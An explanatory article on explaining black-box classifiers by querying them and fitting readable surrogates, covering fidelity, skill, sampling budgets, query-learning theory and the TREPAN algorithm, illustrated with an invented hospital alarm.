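# Explaining black-box classifiers by sampling inputs and analysing outputs, and what the explanations give operators

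## What it means to explain a classifier from its answers

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label for it, or a score from which a label follows. Lenders use classifiers to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who need a doctor soon. Many return no reasons with their labels or scores. Black-box explanation is machine learning research that tries to recover those reasons without examining the classifier's internal workings. A researcher submits chosen inputs, records the answers, and fits a description that people can read. The work goes back to attempts in the 1990s to extract rules from trained neural networks. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, helped by an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and by a European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. That law gave people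 some right to an account of automated decisions about them, though legal scholars disagree about how much. Much of the vocabulary below comes from *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018).

### Classifiers and black boxes

Guidotti and colleagues treat a classifier as a function b. It takes an input x, made up of values for m features (recorded properties of the case, such as age or a blood reading), and returns a label y = b(x). The function can be a neural network, rules written by experts, or a mixture. Two programs that give the same answer to every input are the same function, even if they compute it differently.

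On the survey's definition, a classifier is a black box if the observer does not know its internals, or knows them but cannot interpret them. COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will reoffend, was a black box because its maker, Northpointe, kept the model secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes even to their owners. Such a network turns an input into a score through many layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the examples, without anyone deciding what any single weight stands for. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, could inspect all 6,963,081 adjustable numbers in their network, but they still described the available methods for finding out which features drove a prediction as inexact.

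Language models can now do some of this reading, but access to the weights seems to help them less than one might expect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write formulas that reproduce models of patients' outcomes after a stroke. For two neural networks, they compared having the weights loaded with using queries alone, where a query is one input submitted to the classifier, together with the answer it returns. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' output with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone. Two small networks are not much evidence, though Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks had a similar result.

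One option is to build a classifier that people can read. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) calls this explanation by design. The developer has the training data and full control, and the explanation serves as one more check on the product. Reverse engineering is harder because the classifier already exists, someone else usually built it, the training data are generally missing, and the investigator sees only its behaviour. The investigator usually collects inputs, runs the black box on them to get labels, treats those labels as if they were correct, and trains a readable model, called a surrogate, on the result. This procedure works on any classifier because it uses nothing from inside the black box.

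The survey lists decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as the recognised readable forms, provided they are small enough for a person to follow. GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the stroke models had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could understand one at a glance. Labelling a method "inherently interpretable" doesn't establish that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers had given that label to attention mechanisms, a component of language networks, before later work cast doubt on what these mechanisms reveal.

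### The example alarm

An invented classifier, small enough to work through by hand, will serve as a common test case for the methods. A hospital uses it to call a doctor to patients who have had a chest scan. It has three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: low oxygen (O), age over 70 (A) and portable scanner used (S). Its score is

score = 0.1 + 0.4 O + 0.1 A + 0.3 (O × S)

and the alarm sounds when the score is above 0.55. Low oxygen holds for 20% of patients, age over 70 for 40% and the portable scanner for 50%, each independently of the others.

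| Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner | Score | Alarm | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | either | 0.1 | silent | 48% |
| no | yes | either | 0.2 | silent | 32% |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 | silent | 6% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 | sounds | 6% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 | sounds | 4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | sounds | 4% |

The choice of scanner should not matter medically, but it affects this classifier's output for patients with low oxygen, and only for them. This is unknown to the operator, the person who uses or supervises the classifier and can accept, question or override its output.

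The flaw is invented but plausible. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the ward patients, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so the make of the scanner could help predict the disease. The researchers noticed the visual differences only when they went through the images by hand. They warned that a pneumonia network could learn to treat a portable scan as a sign of illness, but they did not demonstrate this.

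Later evidence suggests that the worry still applies. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports a test of a chest X-ray classifier in which the image's view position sometimes pointed towards the right answer and sometimes away from it. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, differed by 0.225 between the two situations. For film rotation, another suspected cue, the difference was 0.046, below the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set beforehand. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs that a medical image model, when used to detect collapsed lungs, responds to the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. They could not determine whether the make of scanner also mattered, because one make accounted for only four collapsed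 lungs in their test set.

### What there is to explain

Guidotti and colleagues divide the explanation of an existing black box into three problems, and the example alarm gives a small instance of each.

The goal of *model explanation* is a readable copy of the whole classifier. For the alarm, an exact copy fits in one sentence: it sounds when oxygen is low and either the patient is over 70 or the scanner was portable.

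*Outcome explanation* gives the reasons for one decision. For example, a 50-year-old patient with low oxygen and a portable scan scores 0.8, and the alarm sounds because of the low oxygen and the portable scanner together. On a fixed scanner, the same patient would have scored 0.5 and the alarm would not have sounded. Such an explanation can be correct for one patient without describing the rest of the classifier's behaviour.

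*Model inspection* aims to show some property of the classifier, most often how its output responds as an input changes. For example, switching every patient from the fixed to the portable scanner raises the alarm's average score from 0.22 to 0.28. A chart of the averages would make the scanner seem unimportant, because the averages combine a rise of 0.3 for patients with low oxygen with no change for the other 80%.

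The survey's fourth category, transparent box design, is the readable-from-the-start approach described above. Three years later, an overlapping team reorganised the scheme in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). The paper sorts methods by whether they explain the whole classifier (global) or one decision (local), and by whether they work on any model or only on one type. It then groups them by the form of explanation the user receives: rules, feature scores, highlighted images or contrasting examples.

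Guidotti and colleagues set aside the question of whether the investigator can query the classifier at will or has only a fixed file of past decisions. They also set aside whether the investigator knows all the features the classifier uses. They found too little written about either question.

Both can decide whether an investigation succeeds. Suppose the hospital hands over old records in which the portable scanner went to every patient in intensive care and to nobody else. "Portable scanner" and "intensive care" then account for the alarms equally well, and no amount of analysis of the file will show which of them the classifier takes as input. One well-chosen query would. Or suppose the records cover all kinds of patients but have no column for the scanner. Patients under 70 with low oxygen now seem to set off the alarm at random, half the time. The best an investigator can do is to average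 over the missing feature, which gives the surrogate

surrogate score = 0.1 + 0.55 O + 0.1 A

with no sign in it that a scanner is involved.

Liu and Yang's audit took place under easy conditions. GPT-6 Astra could query the models freely and had a full list of the 25 inputs. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, and a script that the researchers wrote for the task, knowing which flaws they had planted, found all 24.

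### Fidelity, accuracy and skill

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which a classifier's label matches the true label. Fidelity is calculated the same way, but it compares a surrogate c with the black box b instead of with the true labels, so it is the share of test cases in which c(x) = b(x).

The surrogate without the scanner passes 0.55 for every patient with low oxygen and for nobody else. It therefore disagrees with the alarm only about low-oxygen patients under 70 on the fixed scanner, who are 6% of the total, so its fidelity is 94%. Even the description "the alarm never sounds" has a fidelity of 86%. When one label is rare, almost any surrogate can have high overall fidelity. Some researchers therefore compute fidelity separately for each label, which gives "the alarm never sounds" a fidelity of zero on the cases where the alarm sounds. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review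 of how to evaluate explanations, records this practice.

An explanation's fidelity can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the patients who need a doctor are exactly those with low oxygen. The alarm misses 6% of patients, so it is 94% accurate. The exact one-sentence copy has 100% fidelity and the same 94% accuracy, while the rule "low oxygen" has 94% fidelity and is 100% accurate. The exact copy describes the alarm better because it reproduces the alarm's errors. Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce a model's errors, so fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate checks.

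Burger also proposes a remedy for percentages that look better than they are, borrowed from weather forecasting. *Skill* compares the surrogate's disagreement with that of a simpler predictor, here a constant guess:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate ÷ disagreement of the constant guess)

Disagreement is the average squared difference from the classifier's score. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than always guessing the classifier's average score, and a negative value means worse. The scanner-free surrogate is exact for patients with normal oxygen and off by 0.15 for the 20% with low oxygen, so its disagreement is 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. The alarm's average score is 0.25, and always guessing 0.25 gives a disagreement of 0.0553, so the surrogate's skill is 1 − 0.0045/0.0553, or about 0.92.

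When the test includes only patients with low oxygen, the only ones for whom the alarm ever sounds, the surrogate's disagreement is 0.0225. The constant guess for this group, 0.69, has a disagreement of 0.0249, so skill falls to about 0.10. This drop comes entirely from changing the evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs used to test the surrogate. Burger found a milder version of the same drop in an experiment with a neural network and 50 inputs close to the line between its two labels. Surrogates fitted around those inputs had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole surrounding region, but only 0.258 very close to the inputs they were meant to explain. A fidelity or skill figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the set of inputs used to measure it.

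Fidelity and accuracy can differ more sharply on real data than in the alarm example. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. Because the models predict amounts rather than labels, the scores are R², which is skill measured against always guessing the average. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. Against actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, while an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. A reader who used the surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs would therefore have done better with the directly fitted model. In a second test, on Californian house prices, the surrogate's predictions were clearly worse than the network's in middle-income areas and better in the richest tenth, although its fidelity was about 0.65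 in both.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is a measurement that people usually hope captures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation correctly describes how the classifier behaves or decides. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

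The alarm shows how an explanation's plausibility can conflict with its faithfulness. "It sounded because the patient's oxygen is low" would satisfy most clinicians, but for the 50-year-old on the portable scanner it omits a condition that was necessary for the alarm to sound. "It sounded because the oxygen is low and someone used the portable scanner" seems absurd but is correct. A faithful explanation of a classifier that is doing something silly ought to look silly, so a hospital that picked its explanation method by asking staff which explanations seemed sensible would be selecting against the ones it most needed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement of quality kept out of tests of faithfulness. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation, which they suggest may be the worst case of all.

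They also argue against calling an explanation faithful because it helps people perform better. A system could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier works.

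Low fidelity counts against an explanation, because a surrogate that gives different answers from the classifier cannot be a correct account of it. High fidelity on a set of inputs is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, as the intensive care records showed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap when researchers study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one, since two models can agree in their predictions but differ in which parts of the input mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and in which region of the inputs. Nobody has a settled way to measure that, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because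 the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

### What an operator needs to know

Different people want different things from an explanation. Pedreschi and colleagues list developers, regulators, auditors and the people whom a decision affects, and want them to be able to ask, among other things, which features matter most and how someone could get a better decision next time. Liu and Yang name three questions for a clinician or regulator facing a prediction model: what it computes, where it is wrong, and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real. Queries can answer the first question directly but not the last, because a flexible model picks up noise and a faithful description of the model includes that noise. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the unflawed stroke models, and only 11% of them held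 in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly drawn pairs of features.

An operator has an output on the screen and must decide quickly whether to act on it, so they mainly need to know what the output responds to and when they can rely on it. In the example alarm, the score responds to oxygen, age and, in patients with low oxygen, the scanner. When oxygen is low, the alarm sounds for any patient over 70, but for a younger patient it depends only on which scanner was used, so a nurse should not be reassured if it stays silent.

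## Choosing which inputs to sample, and how many

An investigator sees the classifier's outputs only for the inputs that someone submitted, so a poor choice of inputs can make an explanation wrong before any fitting starts. The choice depends first on whether the investigator gets scores, only labels, or only a file of old decisions.

### Scores, labels and old records

A score provides more information than a label. The example alarm stays silent both for a 50-year-old with normal oxygen and for one with low oxygen on a fixed scanner, but the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so two queries are enough to show that oxygen matters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested how few queries a customer would need to copy a model behind a paid prediction service. Copying neural networks and models with several classes took up to 100 times as many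 queries with labels alone as with scores. Scores also helped them copy decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, and on one service the confidence score could be used to identify the leaf. The researchers copied a credit-risk tree with 1,150 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

Someone who has only old records is much worse off. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analysed an auditor who receives a random sample of cases with the classifier's decisions and the explanations its owner gave. A local explanation describes the classifier in some region around a case, so checking it takes several records from that region. If the region fixes the values of 20 independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, only about one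 record in a million falls inside it. They conclude that such auditing is practically impossible when there are many features, unless the explanations cover large regions or the auditor gets more access to the model.

### Which cases the explanation covers

An explanation's fitting distribution is the set of inputs an investigator uses to build it, together with their frequencies. It can differ from the evaluation distribution, and both can differ from the cases an operator meets. The description "the alarm never sounds" had 86% fidelity on the hospital's patients, but it has only 62.5% when all eight combinations of the alarm's features are weighted equally, because the alarm sounds for three of them. Tramèr and colleagues reported both kinds of figure for their copies. One copy of a neural network, built with 1,112 queries, matched the original on 98.2% of inputs resembling its training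 data and on 94.3% of inputs spread evenly over all possible values.

A result from one distribution carries over to another only within limits. If no kind of case is more than c times as common among patients as in the test sample, each disagreement counts at most c times as much, so

disagreement among patients ≤ c × disagreement in the sample

In the equal-weight sample, each combination has a share of 12.5%. The most common combinations among patients (normal oxygen, under 70, either scanner) each have a share of 24%, so c is 1.92, and a 1% disagreement rate in the sample could be at most 1.92% on the wards. If some kind of patient never appears in the sample, no value of c is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, make the same point about learning in general. Even a learner who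 can query any input needs some knowledge of which inputs occur, because otherwise all the real cases might be among the inputs it didn't query.

### Ways of drawing inputs

Real records are the natural choice for describing how a classifier treats its usual cases, because they preserve the combinations of features that occur in practice. However, a sample of them will contain few rare cases. An investigator interested in one patient can instead resample the records most similar to that patient's. This keeps the inputs realistic, but there are few such records when the patient is unusual.

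Random noise takes less computation and fills the gaps between records, but it can produce impossible inputs. In one of Burger's tests, about 73% of inputs made this way broke a physical constraint, mostly by including negative amounts of money, while resampled neighbours broke none. A grid covers every combination, which suits the example alarm because it has only eight, but ten features with five values each would need 9,765,625 queries.

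Several methods make new inputs that stay close to real ones. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) put each feature on a bell-curve scale according to its rank, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the part that the prediction missed, and convert the result back, so that an altered value still fits the rest of its record. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the old ones, provided that a Gaussian copula (a bell-curve model) describes how the features depend on each other. For text and images, a generative model can produce the new inputs. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variants of a sentence, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills in parts of a picture realistically, which takes more computation than simpler masking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*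 (2026) points out that this adds another model that needs checking.

The investigator can also choose each query based on the previous answers. Suppose the hospital's software calls oxygen "low" below some undisclosed reading between 70 and 100. Querying the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on, locates the cut-off to within 0.1 in nine queries. Random readings would need about 600 to narrow the gap that far on average. According to Wang and Dughmi, random sampling generally needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, while this halving search needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). The search fails if the classifier reacts only to a narrow range of readings, such as 91.3 to 91.4, because both ends of the full range then give the same answer. Queries concentrated around a cut-off also can't be used to estimate overall fidelity,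 which needs a separate random sample.

### What a number of queries buys

Suppose an investigator has settled on a surrogate and wants to know its fidelity for the hospital's patients. They draw n patients at random, query the alarm on each, and record how often the surrogate agrees. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this share is off by t or more:

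chance of an error of t or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(40) ÷ (2t²). A margin of two percentage points therefore requires 3.689 ÷ 0.0008, or 4,612 queries, and a margin of one point requires 18,445. These numbers do not depend on how many features the classifier uses. Because the inequality covers the worst case, fewer queries can be enough. If the true agreement is near 94%, the normal approximation gives a two-point margin with about 540 queries.

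A different calculation applies when the surrogate and the classifier agree on every sampled input. If they disagree on a share p of patients, the chance that n random queries find no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 queries without a disagreement, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a hospital that scans 50,000 patients a year, the two could still disagree on about 50 of them.

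By the same formula, if the classifier does something odd on 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 random queries have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of missing it. Reducing that risk to 5% takes 2,995 queries, and a single hit shows only that the odd behaviour exists, not which features cause it. The results are less conclusive for small groups. About 120 of 3,000 random patients will be over 70 with low oxygen and a portable scan, so finding no disagreements among them only puts their disagreement rate below about 2.5%. If that group matters, the investigator should sample it separately.

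These figures assume that the investigator chose the surrogate before drawing the test queries. Someone who searches through many surrogates for one that fits the queries may simply find a lucky one. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the standard correction. If a surrogate from a list of H candidates matches every query, its disagreement rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, once

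n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Three yes/no features allow 256 different labelling rules, so 171 queries are enough for at most 5% disagreement at 95% confidence. There are at most about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ trees with eight leaves over 30 yes/no features, yet the same guarantee needs only 769 queries. It holds only if some tree of that size matches every answer, and often none will.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to guarantee the fidelity of trees extracted from language models, relative to a stated input distribution. It also gives a formula for trees that disagree with the classifier on a few queries, but the formula appears to contain an error. With no disagreements, two candidate trees, and ε and δ both at 1%, it gives 70 queries. A tree that is wrong on just over 1% of inputs would match the classifier on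 all 70 about half the time, while δ allows only a 1% chance of failure.

### Easy classifiers and hard ones

What matters most for the cost of a full description is the form of the classifier. A logistic model, one of the most common classifiers, computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ)))

Taking ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) undoes the curve and leaves the weighted sum in the inner brackets, which has m + 1 unknown numbers. If the scores are exact, m + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. One way is to query the input with every feature at zero, which gives b, then switch on one feature at a time. Tramèr and colleagues recovered their logistic models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

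The method depends on knowing the form of the scoring function in advance. An investigator who wrongly assumes that the alarm's score is a plain weighted sum would think four queries are enough. The score is 0.1 with all features off, 0.5 with only low oxygen on, 0.2 with only age on, and 0.1 with only the portable scanner on, so the scanner appears to have no effect. But a fifth query with both low oxygen and a portable scanner returns 0.8, where the weighted sum predicts 0.5.

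Suppose a classifier has 30 yes/no features and returns "yes" for exactly one combination and "no" for all others. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and each "no" rules out only one. Trying them all would cost about $537,000 at Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries. If the classifier instead returned a score that rose slightly with each matching feature, 31 queries would be enough, one for a starting combination and one for switching each feature to see which setting was right. Both classifiers have the same number of features, but the first gives a near miss the same "no" as any other wrong combination. Random testing on patients would almost certainly miss the "yes" combination too. That may not matter if the combination arises only by chance, but it matters a great deal if someone planted it and knows how to trigger it.

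### What learning theory adds

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied learners that can ask two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks for the label of one chosen input. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete copy of the classifier, and the reply either confirms the copy or gives an input on which it is wrong. No real classifier answers equivalence queries, so the standard substitute, described in the 2025 survey, is to compare the copy with the classifier on roughly ln(1/δ) ÷ ε random inputs.

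The example alarm shows how the two work together, even if it returns only labels. The investigator starts with all three features on, and the alarm sounds. Switching off low oxygen silences it, so the investigator turns that feature back on. The alarm still sounds with age switched off, so age stays off. Switching off the scanner as well silences the alarm, so the investigator turns the scanner feature back on. This gives a first rule: the alarm sounds if oxygen is low and the scanner is portable. The rule misses the 4% of patients who are over 70 and have low oxygen and a fixed scanner. A random sample of 74 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the switching procedure from that patient gives the missing rule, that the alarm sounds if oxygen is low and the patient is over 70, which completes the description.

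This procedure works for any classifier in which switching a feature on never turns the alarm off, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of features and rules. Chosen queries also help when only k of many features matter. Given two inputs with different labels, the investigator can change half of the differing features from one input's values to the other's, see whether the label changes, and repeat. With 1,000 features, about ten steps find one that matters. Learning the whole classifier then takes time polynomial in the number of features and 2ᵏ, which is too long if k is 30. For unrestricted descriptions made of k "and" rules joined by "or", the best known running time was also polynomial in 2ᵏ from 1992 until *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) improved on it.

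Efficient methods can learn a decision tree's behaviour from queries, but their output may be a formula that nobody would want to read. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding a tree as small as the original is NP-hard, even if it only has to be approximately correct, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. Their proof holds even if the learner has a full description of the classifier, so opening the black box would not remove the problem. If every combination of features is equally common, however, a method by Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, comes close to being efficient. Whether a fully polynomial method exists for this case was an open question in 2022 (*Open Problem*). Patients are not spread evenly over all combinations, so practical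 methods usually settle for a good tree. Among larger trees, actively choosing new queries greatly reduced overfitting, where a tree reproduces accidents of its sample (*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, 2017).

### Inputs that never occur

Suppose the hospital changes its practice and uses portable scanners for half of its patients with low oxygen and for no one else. Portable scans now make up 10% of the total. If an investigator samples oxygen level and scanner type separately, at their overall rates, 8% of the sample will be patients with normal oxygen and a portable scan, a combination that none of the hospital's patients have. Patients with low oxygen and a portable scan will make up 2% of the sample, although they are 10% of real patients.

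This can change the explanation completely. Compare the alarm's formula with a second one:

score = 0.1 + 0.4 O + 0.1 A + 0.3 (O × S)

score = 0.1 + 0.4 O + 0.1 A + 0.3 S

Under the new practice, S is 1 only when O is 1, so the two formulas give the same score to every real patient. Training on those patients could have produced either formula. But if the investigator switches the scanner for everyone, the average effect is 0.06 under the first formula and 0.3 under the second, because switching creates combinations of S and O that no real patient has, and the formulas differ only on those.

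Changing features separately can produce unrealistic inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where this method tests pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of retired children. Hooker and Mentch also trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on 200 simulated points with two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The forest reproduced the true pattern where it had data, but elsewhere its predictions also depended on the irrelevant feature.

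*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls behaviour on such inputs extrapolation rather than interpretation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the forest does respond to the irrelevant feature there, so an explanation that reports this correctly describes what the program would do. But the same explanation is misleading for an operator who asks why the alarm treats today's patients as it does. Burger takes the more useful position that hypothetical inputs are legitimate if the investigator says that they are the subject.

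Unreal inputs can be useful. If the fixed scanner breaks down and everyone gets a portable scan, the impossible patients become real, and the two formulas give them different scores. A stress test can reveal this beforehand. Unreal inputs can also separate features that always occur together, as with the intensive care records, and greatly reduce the number of queries needed. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which each record's second reading is exactly the negative of its first. A tree that requires the first reading to be at least i and the second at least −i accepts just one record, and finding it may require querying nearly every record. An investigator who may invent inputs can set the second reading very high and search for the cut-off in the first by repeatedly halving the range. This takes 14 queries for 10,000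 records.

Detailed outputs from the classifier can partly make up for being limited to existing records. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) show in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* that if every leaf of a small tree has its own label, the number of queries to existing records grows only with the number of features plus the logarithm of the number of records. A distinct score for each leaf would serve the same purpose.

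### What sampling cannot show

These budgets cover only the features the investigator can vary. Suppose the alarm's test screen has fields for oxygen and age, and the software automatically fills in "fixed scanner". The alarm then sounds exactly when oxygen is low and the patient is over 70. A surrogate with that rule will agree with it on every query, whether there are 100 or a million. On the wards, where half the scans are portable, the surrogate is wrong for about 6% of patients, all of them under 70 with low oxygen and a portable scan. The investigator can detect a hidden feature if it changes between queries, as the scanner did in the records with no column for it, but not if it stays constant during testing.

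Sampling also gives no information about regions it never reaches. If two classifiers agree on every queried input, the investigator cannot tell them apart without an assumption about their form, however much they differ elsewhere. Someone who knows that a model is logistic can infer its behaviour on unqueried inputs from a few dozen answers, but for a neural network of unknown design there is usually no such assumption to rely on. The confidence figures also apply only to the population sampled. If the hospital opens a ward with different patients, 3,000 error-free queries from the old wards put no limit on the error rate in the new one.

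## Describing the whole classifier: readable copies and effect curves

An investigator can describe a whole classifier by fitting a global surrogate, a readable model that stands in for the classifier on every input. The surrogate's outputs can differ from the classifier's, however. The investigator can instead chart how the classifier's output changes with each feature, or summarize that change as an importance score. Such a chart is usually a correct average of the classifier's outputs, but it is easy to misread.

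### Fitting a readable copy

The method of fitting a readable model to the classifier's own labels has changed little since the 1990s. A global surrogate is a small tree, rule list or additive model fitted this way. The investigator measures its fidelity on held-out inputs and, if it is too low, fits a larger surrogate, repeating until the fidelity is acceptable or the surrogate is too big to read.

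Fitting a tree means choosing its questions one at a time, so that each separates the labels as well as possible. A common yardstick is Gini impurity. If the classifier sounds the alarm for a share p of some group, then

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Impurity is zero when everyone in the group gets the same label. The gain from a question is the group's impurity minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two groups it creates. For the example alarm, p is 0.14 and the impurity is 0.241. A question about oxygen gains 0.157, one about the scanner 0.007 and one about age 0.005, so oxygen comes first. Patients with normal oxygen never set off the alarm, so that branch needs no more questions. Among patients with low oxygen, the scanner gains 0.18 and age 0.12, so the scanner comes second and age last.

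| Questions allowed | Surrogate | Fidelity | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | never alarm | 86% | 0 |
| one | alarm if oxygen is low | 94% | 0.57 |
| two | alarm if oxygen is low and the scanner portable | 96% | 0.71 |
| three | alarm if oxygen is low and either the scanner is portable or the patient is over 70 | 100% | 1 |

Skill here compares labels and takes "never alarm" as the constant guess, so for the one-question tree it is 1 − 6/14.

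The rule has 94% fidelity overall, but all its errors fall on patients with low oxygen, so it is wrong for 30% of that group. It also omits the scanner. The overall figure is high because the other 80% of patients are easy to get right. An investigator might stop at one question and miss these problems, because 94% looks good and the rule makes medical sense. Fidelity reported separately would have been 70% for patients with low oxygen and 100% for the rest.

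The test inputs also need to be ones the surrogate was not trained on. Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as agreement on the same instances used to train the surrogate. By that measure, a tree with a separate leaf for every training record scores 100%, however poorly it matches the classifier on other inputs.

### TREPAN

Early methods for extracting rules from neural networks mostly worked through the internal units one by one, and larger networks tended to produce larger rule sets. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) proposed querying the network instead. Their algorithm, TREPAN, needs only the labels the network assigns to inputs, so it also works on other classifiers.

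TREPAN's main advance concerns a shortage of data. Each question in a tree divides the records, so the questions near the bottom rest on very few of them. Suppose the investigator has 300 patient records. About 60 patients have low oxygen, 30 of those had a fixed scanner, and only 12 of the 30 are over 70. TREPAN sets a minimum number of labelled inputs for every node (a point in the tree where a question or a final label goes) and makes up any shortfall with queries. The minimum was 1,000 in the original paper, so the node with 30 records would get 970 new inputs. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, explains how the algorithm draws them:

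1. It collects the answers on the path down to the node, here "low oxygen" and "fixed scanner". Every new input must satisfy them.
2. It estimates the distribution of each remaining feature. For a categorical feature it counts how often each value occurs. For a numerical one it places a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves.
3. It bases these estimates on the records that reached the node only if a statistical test finds that some feature is distributed differently there. Otherwise it keeps the estimates from higher up the tree, which rest on more data.
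4. It draws a value for each feature separately and submits the result to the classifier.

TREPAN expands the tree where the most fidelity is at stake. It gives each node the priority

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the classifier on them. After the alarm's first question, the low-oxygen node has a priority of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the other node has zero.

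The questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For patients with low oxygen, it would start with "portable scanner" and then find that requiring at least one of "portable scanner" and "over 70" separates the labels perfectly. Its tree for the alarm would need two questions instead of three.

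A node becomes a leaf once enough inputs have reached it and all have the same label. The number required is

n = z² × (1 − ε) ÷ ε

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε at 5%, that comes to 52 matching answers. The exact calculation for error-free samples would require 59, so the rule is slightly lenient. The user also sets a limit on the size of the tree. In the thesis version, TREPAN then returns whichever of its successive trees had the highest fidelity on records held back for the purpose.

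In the original paper, fidelity on test records ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four tasks. Craven's thesis covered six tasks and used larger samples of at least 10,000 inputs per node. In the table, a "direct tree" is one that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, built from the training data without using the network. All figures are averages over several runs.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Direct tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions | Conditions in them |
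|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
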